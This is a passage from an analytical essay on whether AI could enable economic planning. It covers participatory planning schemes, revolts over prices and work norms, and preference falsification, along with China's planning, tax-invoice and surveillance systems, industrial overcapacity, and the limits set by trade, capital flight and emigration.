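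Some supporters of planning want to go further than Wootton without handing power to experts. In *Democracy and Economic Planning* (1988), the British economist Pat Devine separates the use of existing factories from decisions to build or close them. For example, bakeries would go on selling bread, and their sales would show what people wanted. A council of bakers, customers, suppliers and neighbours would decide whether the town needed another bakery, within priorities set by an elected assembly. Hayek assumed that people have to agree before there can be a plan, but Devine expects them to reach agreement by negotiating, as they learn how their demands would burden others.

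Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel developed "participatory economics" in the early 1990s. Instead of a council of this kind for each investment, it has groups of workers propose what they will make and what inputs they need, and groups of consumers propose what they want. A board adjusts estimated prices by trial and error, as in Lange's scheme, but this happens before production starts, with participants revising their proposals until the totals match. Consumers can make their requests anonymously, so the method does not depend on watching them.

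Critics worry about how much time this would take. The economist Nancy Folbre also warned of a "dictatorship of the sociable", in which people who like meetings get their way. AI could reduce the work by drafting proposals, but a council that approved whatever the software drafted would again be delegating its decisions. The larger problem is the lack of evidence, since no country has run its economy by either method. The best-known similar practice is the participatory budget of Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents have helped allocate part of the city's investment since 1989.

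### Prices, work norms and revolts

When the price of bread rises in a market, shoppers can blame the baker, the harvest or the government. As Hayek pointed out, nobody consciously decides a competitive price. Under a plan with fixed prices, one authority decides it, and everyone starts paying more on the same day. That authority usually employs them too, and sets their wages and work norms (the output required for standard pay). A bricklayer who earns 20 marks for a norm of 100 bricks gets 22 marks for laying 110. If the state raises the norm to 110, the same work earns only 20. Every bricklayer in the country then has the same complaint against the state at the same time.

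Five revolts in Soviet-type economies began with decisions like these.

| | Decision | Response | Did the government withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1953 | Raise work norms by at least 10 per cent | Strikes and protests in hundreds of places. Soviet tanks ended them, and at least 55 people died. | Yes, on 16 June, a day before the revolt spread across the country |
| Novocherkassk, Soviet Union, 1962 | Raise meat prices by about 30 per cent and butter by 25 per cent, soon after a local plant had cut piece rates | Workers struck and marched. Troops and police killed 26 people, and courts later sentenced seven to death. | No |
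| Poland, 1970 | Raise food prices shortly before Christmas | Workers in the Baltic ports struck. Troops and police killed about 45 people, and the party leader fell. | Yes, but only from March 1971, after textile workers in Łódź went on strike |
| Poland, 1976 | Raise meat prices by about 69 per cent and double the price of sugar | Strikes broke out in Radom, Ursus and Płock. Police beat and jailed workers. | Yes, within a day |
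| Poland, 1980 | Raise meat prices by moving more meat into dearer shops | Strikes spread across the country, and the government agreed to allow independent unions. | Not in general. It mostly offered higher pay. |

These revolts began because people objected to a cut in what they could buy and to having had no say in it, not because of policing. Their demands quickly became political because the ruling party controlled the unions as well as the prices, which left them nowhere else to take their complaints. East German builders who began by complaining about work norms were soon part of a movement calling for free elections. Repression then gave people new grievances. In Poland, the treatment of the 1976 strikers led intellectuals to found a committee to defend them, which later helped the strikers of 1980. The premise about policing and consent is therefore partly right, but it omits that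 revolts more often began with a decision people could not contest.

The revolts also made planning harder. The political scientist Jeffrey Kopstein argues that after 1953 East German workers had something like a veto over higher work norms. Soviet leaders kept the 1962 price rise but did not risk another general increase in meat and butter prices until 1991, and paid growing subsidies instead. If a government is afraid to raise prices when shops sell out, people will have to queue however good its calculations are.

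These five cases are famous because they went badly, so they exaggerate the danger. Hungary raised food prices sharply in 1979 without a comparable revolt. The problem also occurs outside planned economies. Egypt's government cut bread subsidies in January 1977 and restored them within days, after deadly riots. France abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax, a form of price correction, after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018. Any government that visibly sets a price can become the target of protest, but a planner sets far more prices. An AI planner could avoid the sudden jumps that set off these protests by making small daily changes, though people would still notice that their wages bought less.

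### What fear hides from a ruler

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wishes in public because of social pressure. A worker who hates a new work norm may applaud it at a factory meeting. The other workers then overestimate support for it and have more reason to applaud too.

Kuran illustrates how suddenly open opposition can spread with an example of ten citizens, each of whom will protest once a certain percentage of the group is already protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. Only the first citizen protests, so the opposition stays at 10 per cent. If a small private disappointment lowers the second citizen's threshold from 20 to 10, the second joins, which brings in the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A ruler who saw only the first protester could not have known whether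 the second citizen's threshold was 20 or 10. Kuran developed the model to explain why almost everyone failed to foresee the revolutions of 1989.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe calls the ruler's side of this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less their praise reveals about their loyalty. In his account, dictators respond by rewarding supporters as well as punishing opponents, and often give more than they need to because they cannot tell how much is enough. A central planner has unusual rewards to offer, such as flats, cars and scarce food, but a flat given to a doubtful supporter cannot go to somebody who needs it more.

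Fear distorts what a planner learns by asking people much more than what it learns from their ordinary shopping, because frightened people still buy the bread they like. But the planner has to ask whether a norm is bearable or whether people would give up tanks for housing, since sales figures don't show either. East Germany received hundreds of thousands of petitions a year, from which officials learned a lot about leaking roofs but little about whether people wanted the party to rule.

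Having AI read everyone's messages would not solve this problem, because people who know that software reads their messages have a reason to falsify those too. A secret ballot or a truly anonymous survey removes that reason. Surveillance can help a ruler find opponents, but a planner who wants honest opinions about the plan is better off promising not to watch, and needs institutions that make the promise believable.

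### Choosing an AI planner's objective

Someone has to give an AI system a goal before it can plan. Parson, who imagined the AI planner Max, thinks Max could correct prices for pollution without a full definition of social welfare. Max would need one once it treated people differently according to their wealth or needs.

Parson suggests that a democracy could settle most of this by choosing four numbers: how much to favour the worse off, how much to discount the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how much weight to give things like a clean environment compared with consumption. A legislature could set them, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could decide.

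Each number matters a great deal. Suppose Max can provide either €100 worth of goods to a household on €40,000 a year or €30 worth to a household on €10,000. If every euro counts equally, the richer household gets the goods. If a euro's weight is inversely proportional to income, the poorer household gets them, because its €30 counts as €120 against the richer household's €100. Similarly, a benefit of €1,000 in fifty years is worth about €608 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only about €87 at 5 per cent.

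This partly answers Hayek. When voters choose a single number, and each has a favourite value and likes others less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative, so the deadlock between the hospital, housing and railway plans cannot arise. An assembly could vote on the four numbers one at a time, which works well if people's views on each number do not depend on the others.

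But the numbers do not define a person's welfare. Parson doubts that welfare is simply whatever people buy, since they also buy things they regret. Parson proposes that a personal AI assistant learn each user's considered wishes and pass on only what Max needs. That would let people define their own welfare, provided nobody else could influence the assistant.

Parson worries most about capture. Anyone who could slightly skew Max's objective could become enormously rich or reshape society, and the result would look like neutral calculation. It is hard to set four broad numbers to favour one company, but many technical steps lie between those numbers and the price of a particular drug. Parson therefore wants explanations of decisions, independent review and compensation for mistakes. People also need to be able to change the objective after seeing its effects, because few voters can predict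 what a discount rate will do.

An experiment by Raphael Koster and colleagues, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), let votes shape the objective directly. Thousands of people played an online investment game with unequal starting funds, and an AI system learned to share out the proceeds in the way that would win the most votes. Its rule took account of how much players had contributed relative to what they started with, and a majority preferred it to rules that humans had designed. Players could try both rules before voting, which citizens of a planned economy could rarely do. A system trained to win votes may also neglect a permanent minority, which is the danger that the courts and rights in Scharpf's account exist to prevent.

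### Allocation by need

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose the more ambitious aim of using AI to help societies provide for genuine needs through universal public services. They object that markets allocate goods by ability to pay and respond to wants that advertising has shaped. An AI as capable as a human at almost all intellectual tasks might understand people's needs better than present institutions do, and find ways to meet them with fewer resources. It would offer a range of sustainable options, and citizens would discuss them and decide by direct democracy.

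They also want AI to get everyone above several minimum standards, in areas such as health and education, while keeping resource use within environmental limits, instead of maximising a single quantity. A planner could write these standards and limits as constraints in a linear programme. This avoids a full ranking of needs as long as all the standards can be met together. If they can't, somebody has to decide whether to miss the standard for health or the one for housing, which brings back Hayek's problem of ranking needs.

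The proposal shares Wootton's confidence that research can discover needs. That confidence seems reasonable for calories and vaccines, but much less so for choosing between a wheelchair for one person and a year of home care for another. Direct democracy would help with such choices only if citizens could also change the list of options. Otherwise, whoever controls the AI that draws up the list could settle much of the question before anyone votes. O'Neill and colleagues present their proposal as a possibility and do not work out the institutions it would need, so it is better evidence of what supporters of planning now hope for than of what would work.

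### Whether people accept an algorithm's decisions

In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan asked just over 200 people in Britain and Germany whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute money they had earned from a series of tasks. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm, but when participants saw the results, they rated the human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended most on their own gains and ideas of fairness. They tolerated a division they disagreed with if it followed a recognisable principle, but reacted very badly to one that followed none.

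Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich studied views of a decision closer to planning, the division of the European Union's budget, with 572 participants in 2020. Participants thought citizens had more of a say when politicians decided alone than under any arrangement involving AI. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but tended to see AI deciding by itself as illegitimate.

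Being able to change the outcome seems to matter too. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) gave nearly 300 people a choice between their own forecasts of students' test scores and a statistical model's. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each one by up to ten points on a 100-point scale. The study tested forecasting, so it is only indirect evidence about allocation, but it suggests that even a limited right to correct an algorithm can make people much more willing to use it.

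The stakes in all these experiments were small. They were higher in England in August 2020, when university places depended on grades set by a statistical model because the pandemic had forced the government to cancel school exams. The exam regulator's model lowered almost 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed for school leavers. Students protested outside the education ministry, many of them because the model had relied on their school's past results. The government abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them. Using an algorithm had not protected ministers from blame, and they gave way almost as quickly as the Polish government had in 1976.

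## China's use of data and AI in economic planning

No government has yet put AI in charge of allocating its economy's resources. China comes closest to having the means, because it has five-year plans, strong AI companies, and electronic records on most firms and residents. People who say that planning and surveillance go together usually have China in mind.

### What the government still plans

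China plans its economy much less than it once did. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, dates the turning point to 1984, when the Communist Party's Central Committee accepted markets and private business while keeping strict control of the media, universities and independent organisations. In 2003 the planning commission, modelled on the Soviet Union's Gosplan, became the National Development and Reform Commission. In 2006 the government changed the word for "plan" in "five-year plan" from *jihua* to *guihua*, which Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, explains as a looser term for strategic guidance. The commission itself estimates that markets now set about 97 per cent of prices.

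The government mainly steers investment rather than telling factories how much to produce. If it wants more batteries, it names them as a priority, state banks lend to battery makers, and local governments compete to attract those firms with cheap land, tax breaks and public investment funds. State firms also dominate sectors such as oil, electricity and telecommunications. A private firm can ignore the priority, but local officials find that harder because the party decides their promotions.

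China still makes annual plans too. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission presented the legislature with its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), which also covers the draft plan for 2026.

### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The current five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. The state news agency released it on 13 March 2026, and it has 62 chapters, according to SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up*. The English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists 20 main targets, of which only eight are binding. These cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain production capacity and energy production capacity. The plan mentions a few other quantities, such as about 200 million tonnes of crude oil a year, but far fewer than the two thousand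 product groups for which Gosplan drew up balances. Economic growth is an "anticipatory" target, which the government expects to meet but does not impose.

The plan includes AI in almost every area of policy. The government wants the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent of the economy by 2030. It intends to keep a national register of data resources, share more data between departments and create a national market for data. Officials would use AI for market supervision, workplace safety and "public security management". For the economy as a whole, the government wants better forecasts, a national balance sheet, and a system that gives early warning when an industry has too much capacity.

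The plan for computing power comes closest to an AI-managed economy. The government wants to monitor computing capacity across the country and schedule its use, so that a company's job can run wherever machines are idle. It also wants AI to help run the electricity grid. But the chapters on AI, prices and economic management don't propose having software set output or prices in general. They leave the "decisive role in resource allocation" to the market, under the party's overall leadership.

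Observers disagree about how much the plan relies on AI. *China's next five-year bet* (MERICS) describes an "all-in embrace", while *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Caixin, 2026) finds the government's tone "remarkably subdued". They may differ partly because AI appears throughout the plan, but mostly as a tool for existing firms and officials.

### The Chinese argument for planning with data

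Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, made the best-known Chinese case for planning with data. He predicted, in 2016 according to Cosmos Institute, that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades because with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". He compared the data to an X-ray or CT scanner for the world economy. Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* links his confidence to the shopping and payment records his companies held. It objects that such records describe past purchases made at market prices. Pirrong later raised a similar objection to Sandbu.

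Ma also suggested in 2016 that the government use big data to prevent crime, as Citizen Lab's *Jason Q. Ng on Ali Baba CEO’s big data surveillance endorsement* (2016) reports. The two proposals draw on similar records, but either could be carried out without the other, since a planner can work from anonymous sales totals.

Some academics took up the idea. The Sichuan economists Wang Binbin and Li Xiaoyan proposed using big data to rebuild economic planning, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *100 years after the Russian Revolution*. In *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, the legal scholar Feng Xiang expects robots to put most people out of work while a few owners of data take the profits. Feng argues that people can tolerate an unequal market as long as it gives most of them jobs, but will demand welfare for all once it no longer does. Feng thinks the state should then take over the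 core AI platforms, and that a state-run AI could allocate resources in place of the market.

Most of this argument is about ownership. Even if Feng is right about jobs, a government could tax the robots' owners, or own the robots itself, and still let markets set prices. Only the last step concerns planning. Feng argues there that a planned economy could work if AI allocates resources rationally, but does not explain which data would make that possible.

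The Chinese economists *The Economist* reported on in August 2026 make a similar promise. According to Вести.ru's summary, they expect a state-run AI to match supply to demand so well that even the unemployed would have what they need. Daron Acemoglu, also quoted there, agrees that AI could transform this matching but warns that large language models tend to concentrate data, whether in a state or in a few corporations. The summary names none of the Chinese economists, so their influence is hard to judge. Those who argue from Marx are probably few. In the Pearls and Irritations article, Yanis Varoufakis says an economics professor told him that only "a tiny minority" of colleagues took Marx seriously, though Varoufakis thinks AI has since strengthened that minority.

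### Chinese critics of the idea

Market economists in China objected almost at once. Zhang Weiying of Peking University answered Ma that data cannot replace entrepreneurs, because they rely on imagination and judgement about things that do not exist yet. His colleague Chen Yuyu has since defended price theory in an essay on the age of AI. In the reader's notes *The New Economist published an essay by Professor Yuyu Chen (PKU)*, aritang endorses the idea of markets as "discovery machines", which would have to find out what AI itself is worth.

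Xu Chenggang is more concerned with institutions. In *Understanding AI from Historical Lessons*, Xu (2018) argues that central planning grew out of earlier overconfidence, when industrial progress convinced some intellectuals that they could understand and direct a whole society. Xu thinks China's main economic problems are not technical, and cites an estimate that Chinese labour productivity was only 15 to 30 per cent of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Xu also fears that governments or monopolies will use big data "to control society, to replace the market, to curtail free speech".

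Xu's claim that state planning can only follow other countries' inventions is harder to assess. Caixin reported that by March 2026 Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models, second only to the United States. But most of the leading developers are private companies that compete fiercely. Their success is evidence that Chinese industrial policy can coexist with innovation, but it doesn't show that a planner could have chosen the winning designs.

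### What the state records

**Electronic tax invoices** would be the most useful of China's data systems to a planner. Suppose a mill sells a machine-maker 100,000 yuan of steel and adds 13,000 yuan of value-added tax. The machine-maker can subtract that 13,000 yuan from the tax it owes on its own sales, but only with a valid invoice from the mill. Buyers therefore insist on invoices, which makes it hard for sellers to hide sales. Each invoice lists both firms, the type of goods and the amount. Since December 2024 the whole country has used a fully digital version, so the tax authority can see much of the trade between firms almost as it happens.

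With enough work, statisticians could turn these invoices into something like Leontief's table of inputs, though in yuan instead of tonnes. The authority already uses them to publish figures on sales by industry and trade between provinces. But the invoices miss informal sales and don't show what customers wanted but could not get, and criminals sell fake ones.

The **digital yuan** is an electronic form of the national currency. By the end of November 2025, people and firms had used it for 3.48 billion payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan. That is small compared with payments through Alipay and WeChat Pay, the private services most people use for everyday shopping. The central bank promises "controllable anonymity", meaning that small payments are private from shops and other users but the authorities can trace suspicious ones. The simplest wallet requires only a phone number, but people must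 show identification to get a number, so their privacy depends on rules that stop the phone company and the central bank from combining their records.

**Social credit** is a loose collection of records and blacklists, most of which concern companies. For example, tax offices grade firms from A to D on how well they comply with tax law, and other regulators keep lists of firms that sell unsafe food or fail to pay wages. The government does not give every citizen a national score that rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones, though many foreigners believe it does.

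The courts keep the best-known list of individuals, which contains more than eight million people and firms that have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. People on it cannot buy plane tickets or seats on most high-speed trains until they comply. The idea of a single score probably came from two other schemes. Ant, the finance company linked to Alibaba, runs a voluntary score called Sesame Credit, which can let customers rent things without a deposit. A few towns also tried awarding points to residents. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, everyone started with 1,000 points and could gain points by volunteering or lose them for traffic offences. These local schemes varied widely, and the central government later told towns not to punish people for low scores.

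**Police systems** come much closer to watching everyone. Police can search footage from a vast network of street cameras by face or number plate and combine it with records of hotel stays, train journeys and phones. Local authorities also rely on human staff under "grid management", which the five-year plan promises to improve. They divide neighbourhoods into small areas and assign each one workers who report anything from a broken lamp to a brewing protest.

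| | Use in allocating resources | Use in political control |
|---|---|---|
| Tax invoices | Tax, economic statistics, loans to small firms | Little direct use, though a tax case can serve to punish a critic |
| Digital yuan | Some subsidies and shopping vouchers | Authorities can trace payments |
| Social credit | Loans, licences and public contracts | Occasional, as when a court blacklisted the journalist Liu Hu after a defamation case |
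| Police cameras and grid workers | Almost none | Central |

The most intrusive systems therefore contribute least to running the economy. If the police turned off every facial-recognition camera, the tax authority would still know how much steel the machine-makers bought, and banks could still use a firm's tax record when deciding on a loan. This is strong evidence against the premise that a planner needs population surveillance, at least for the kind of planning China does. The evidence is weaker for full quantity planning, which would require more information about both production and what people want.

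However, data collected for ordinary economic or medical purposes is sometimes used for surveillance. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined an app that police used in Xinjiang, where the government was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. The app directed officers to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity. Power companies need meter readings for billing and planning supply, and the readings became grounds for suspicion only because the police had access to them. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou misused a health app by giving red codes meant for people at risk of Covid to 1,317 customers of failing rural banks, many of whom planned to protest. The codes prevented them from travelling. The government punished five officials after a public outcry. Both cases show that surveillance is a likely consequence of collecting personal data under an unchecked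 government.

### Police demand and the AI industry

Political control may still have helped China's AI industry and so indirectly improved the tools available to a planner. The main evidence is "AI-tocracy" (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and identified the contracts for facial recognition.

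The researchers found that after unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the next quarter. Police bought the technology where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it worked. The researchers instead looked at how much unrest occurred in weather that makes people more likely to gather outside and protest. Such weather produced less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

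The firms also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a contract than before, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues suggest that police contracts help firms innovate and that the resulting technology helps the regime stay in power.

The weather comparison depends on reports of unrest. If places with more cameras also censored news more effectively, protests there could have happened without being reported. The study also covers an early stage of the industry, when facial recognition was one of the main commercial uses of AI. Chinese firms now sell language models to businesses and the public, and the police are a much less important customer.

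More recent evidence suggests that the cameras have not ended protest. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded more than 900 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2024 and nearly 1,400 in the same quarter of 2025. Many were about unpaid wages or unfinished flats. Better recording could account for some of the increase, and the technology may still stop small protests from becoming large ones. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on organisation than on technology. He estimates that roughly 1 per cent of the population act as informants, which is a smaller share than in East Germany but still well over ten million people.

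None of this is economic planning. The police departments studied in "AI-tocracy" bought products from competing firms, as they would buy ordinary equipment. The study explains how an authoritarian state can encourage a technology, and the explanation would apply equally to one that did not intervene in the rest of its economy.

### Whether better data has prevented waste

China's recent record gives little sign that it wastes less investment now than when officials worked from monthly reports, as would be expected if poor information were the main obstacle to good planning. The five-year plan describes the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand as "acute". Producer prices fell year on year in every month from October 2022 to the end of 2025. *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) blames the country's economic governance for a "vicious cycle"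 of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. Ben Bland's introduction to Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel* also points to the property slump, which weakened household spending and local governments' finances.

In 2025 three IMF economists, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao, estimated that China's industrial policy costs about 4 per cent of GDP a year in subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. They also estimated that this support lowers the economy's overall productivity by about 1.2 per cent, because it draws labour and capital into less productive uses. The productivity estimate is less certain than the cost estimate because it depends on a model of how firms would behave without the support.

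Better data may not prevent overcapacity. Suppose the country will buy 10 million electric cars a year and ten provinces each build enough plants to make 2 million. Half the capacity will stand idle. Every governor can see this in the national figures, but a governor who closes a plant loses its jobs and tax revenue, while the other nine provinces gain customers. So each governor keeps the local plants open, with cheap loans if necessary, and hopes that another province will close some. Kornai's soft budget constraint works the same way.

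Xi Jinping, China's leader, evidently understood the problem. In July 2025 he asked whether every province had to develop the same industries, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles. With the early-warning system in the new plan, governors will learn sooner that there are too many factories, but this will help only if somebody has the authority and the will to close them.

A supporter of central planning could reply that China has too little of it, since its provinces compete without a binding production plan. The steel industry's experience partly supports this argument. Between 2016 and 2018 the central government ordered cuts in steelmaking capacity and closed about 150 million tonnes of it, and it needed to monitor only the mills. But official steel output rose from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than a billion in 2020 because the surviving mills produced more. (Illegal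 mills that closed had not reported their output, so the true increase was smaller.) The binding orders closed plants without changing local governments' reasons to want more steel.

Overcapacity has also brought some benefits. Varoufakis reports that loyal Chinese academics point to successes in green energy, electric vehicles and fast railways. Subsidised rivalry between provinces helped make solar panels and batteries very cheap, and a cautious planner might have stopped building long before that happened. It is unclear whether China could have had most of those gains for less than 4 per cent of GDP a year.

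### Local figures in the age of digital records

Data can help the central government catch false reports. Chinese provinces have long exaggerated their growth because officials' careers depend on growth. Liaoning admitted in 2017 that it had faked its fiscal figures for several years. In 2019 Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song recalculated industrial output from value-added tax records, which local officials find harder to fake because firms have to pay the tax. They concluded that official figures overstated national growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. The national statistics office had corrected the provinces' exaggerations fairly well until 2008, but not afterwards. The government already had the tax data that revealed the problem, so it lacked either the will to use them or the freedom to publish the result.

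New records also create new ways to cheat. In 2025 Chinese carmakers and dealers drew criticism for "zero-mileage used cars". A dealer registers a new car as sold to help meet a sales target, then sells it as second-hand although nobody has driven it. Some local governments encouraged exports of such cars because the exports raised the reported value of local trade. China has a complete electronic register of vehicles, and the entry for each of these cars was correct, but it was a mistake to treat registration as proof that a driver had wanted the car. Soviet planners made a similar mistake when they treated the production of tinned seaweed as proof of demand for it.

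In August 2026 a leading party journal acknowledged a related gap between official statistics and everyday life. It compared economic data to a thermometer and people's experience to the "feels-like temperature", according to China Economic Review's *Party journal acknowledges gap between AI boom, olders industries* (2026). The journal insisted that both were real but conceded that the rapid spread of AI had made the gap more obvious. An accurate total can still obscure the difference between a thriving chip firm and a struggling textile mill.

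The AI boom is repeating the pattern on a small scale. Farquharson (2026) reports in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that the government supported AI-made entertainment with grants and subsidies, partly to create jobs, and that short AI dramas soon faced oversupply and a backlash from viewers. Chinese economists in the same survey worry about a larger imbalance, in which firms replace workers with AI while demand is already weak, households have less to spend, prices fall further and firms have even more reason to cut staff. On 23 October 2026 the central government told local authorities to be prudent about the pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries.

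The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang, quoted by the Asia Global Institute, thinks China is investing more heavily in advanced technology than any large country has before during both a slowdown and a local debt crisis. Ang wants the government to support older industries and displaced workers while the new industries grow. Cui Zhiyuan, whose views Sinification summarises, would raise household incomes through profit-sharing and more generous welfare instead of only restricting supply. Under either policy, the government would have to decide who should receive more of the country's income, and it already has enough data to start making those decisions.

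## Why one state's plan depends on other states

The argument's fifth premise is that a plan in one state fails because of what other states do, so states must agree. China's provinces keep building car plants that the country doesn't need, even though they are all under one government. States compete too, and nobody can order them to stop. Foreign countries can certainly disrupt a plan, but a government that can protect its plan by controlling its own border doesn't need their agreement.

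The outside world can upset a state's plan in five ways. Traders can take goods out of the country or refuse to supply them. Owners can move their money abroad, and workers can leave. A rival state can gain a lead in weapons or technology, and harm such as smoke can spread from a neighboring state.

### Three games between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to plan their economies. Each scores 4 if both plan and 2 if neither does. A critic of planning would reject these scores, but they help separate the question of whether planning is good from the question of whether a good plan needs agreement. The answer to the second depends on what happens when only one state plans.

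| | Lone planner's score | Its rival's score | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider game | 1 | 5 | Don't plan, whatever the other does |
| Assurance game | 1 | 3 | Plan only if the other probably will |
| Go-it-alone game | 3 | 3 | Plan, whatever the other does |

In the free-rider game, a state whose partner plans can raise its score from 4 to 5 by not planning, so a promise to plan isn't enough. A penalty of more than 1 point would solve the problem if somebody could impose it. Repeated dealings might also work. If the partner responds to a broken promise by never planning again, the state that broke it gains 1 point this year and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping the promise is then better for any government that values each year at more than a third of the year before, as long as each state can see what the other is doing.

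In the assurance game, each state prefers to plan if the other does, so neither wants to cheat. The only risk is planning alone. With these scores, a state should plan if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, so credible information can replace enforcement. In the go-it-alone game, a state does better by planning whatever the other does, so no treaty is necessary.

### Trade

A planner that keeps bread cheaper than it is abroad can stop most of the resulting outflow without other states' help, by taxing exports or banning private ones. The Soviet government, for example, made foreign trade a state monopoly in 1918. Border controls work less well for goods the planner needs to import. They cannot make foreigners sell it oil, or make them pay enough for its exports to cover the cost of that oil.

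In *Economic Planning and International Order* (1937), Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued that national plans also turn trade into disputes between governments. He imagined a shipment of sardines from Utopia to Ruritania. If private merchants make the deal and the fish arrive rotten, they can go to court. If two governments make it, the dispute is between sovereign states, and no court above them can enforce a ruling. A few large state trading boards would also replace many small dealers, so prices would depend on bargaining strength and could jump when a minister changed. Loans between countries would become a matter of "high diplomacy".

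Robbins thought national planning could lead to war. People in Buckinghamshire lose nothing by their county not owning Oxfordshire, because they can trade, invest and work there. But if South Wales were a separate state, and England shut out its coal and its unemployed miners, the Welsh would have good reason to want more territory. Planning would turn differences in natural resources into grievances between whole peoples. It would also make a world plan harder to agree on, because the citizens of a state that owned its oil would not want to share it.

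Robbins drew his evidence mostly from market economies. For example, he thought British restrictions on rubber exports had badly strained relations with the United States. Japan's silk sales to America fell after 1929, and countries that shut out its other goods made the adjustment harder. These cases show that trade restrictions cause resentment, whoever imposes them. They count against quantity planning mainly because it requires such restrictions and a market economy does not. But state trading causes less conflict than Robbins feared. State-owned companies now produce more than half of the world's oil, and although governments have fought over oil and withheld it, most cargoes arrive without a diplomatic incident.

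Robbins accepted that a country the size of the United States had little to fear from a fall in demand for one export. A large planning state with its own raw materials is therefore close to the go-it-alone game. A small one is closer to the assurance game, because it would do much better with reliable partners. But those partners only need to sign and keep ordinary trade contracts, which they can do without planning their own economies.

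### Capital flight

France shows how hard it can be to keep money at home. In 1981 François Mitterrand's new government raised wages and public spending and began nationalising banks and large industrial firms. Money left the country and imports grew. By March 1983 the government had devalued the franc three times and limited most holidaymakers to 2,000 francs a year in foreign currency. It then turned to austerity. Strict controls did not save the original policy, though capital flight was only part of the trouble, since France was stimulating its economy while its neighbours were cutting back.

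One reason is that exporters can use trade to hide transfers of money abroad. An exporter who sells €1 million of machinery can send the authorities an invoice for €800,000 and leave the difference in a foreign bank. To catch this, officials need the true price, but the foreign bank's government may not want to help because it gains from the deposit. Capital flight therefore resembles the free-rider game for a government that plans only part of its economy. Border control slows it, and an agreement to share bank records would slow it more. Capital flight is a much smaller problem for a state that already owns the factories and banks, because few private owners remain to take money out.

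AI companies can move more easily than steelworks. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), describes Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the sale in April 2026. Manus abandoned the deal in August. A government, at least one as powerful as China's, can therefore keep some control over a firm that has already left. China did this without any planning agreement with Singapore or the United States.

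### Emigration from East Germany

East Germany is a good test of what happens when people can leave a planned economy. Until August 1961, East Germans could reach the West by crossing a street in Berlin. About half a million people crossed between the two halves of the city each day, counting both directions, according to the city's page *Construction of the Berlin Wall*.

German History in Documents and Images' *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)* reports that around 2.7 million people left East Germany for good between 1949 and August 1961, out of a population of roughly 18 million. Country Studies gives nearly 3.5 million, perhaps because it starts counting earlier. Departures peaked at about 330,000 in 1953, the year of the revolt over work norms, and were still around 200,000 in 1960. About half of those who left were under 25. German History in Documents and Images' *Occupational Breakdown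 of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)* shows that about a fifth of those who left up to 1959 had worked in industry and manufacturing. Mises Wiki's *East Germany*, a source hostile to socialism, reports that a fifth of the country's doctors went west between 1954 and 1961.

When doctors trained at the state's expense leave to treat patients in Hamburg, the state loses what it spent on them, and the planner can no longer rely on having the workers that next year's targets require. To keep people, the planner has to offer pay closer to what they could earn abroad, even if the plan was meant to make incomes more equal.

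But an exodus can happen without central planning. Ireland, which had a market economy, lost about 400,000 people to net emigration between 1951 and 1961, roughly 14 per cent of its population. East Germany lost about 15 per cent in twelve years. Both bordered a richer country where people spoke the same language and newcomers could work. Planning probably made East Germany poorer than it would otherwise have been. Political repression and the forced collectivisation of farms in 1960 gave people more reasons to leave, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

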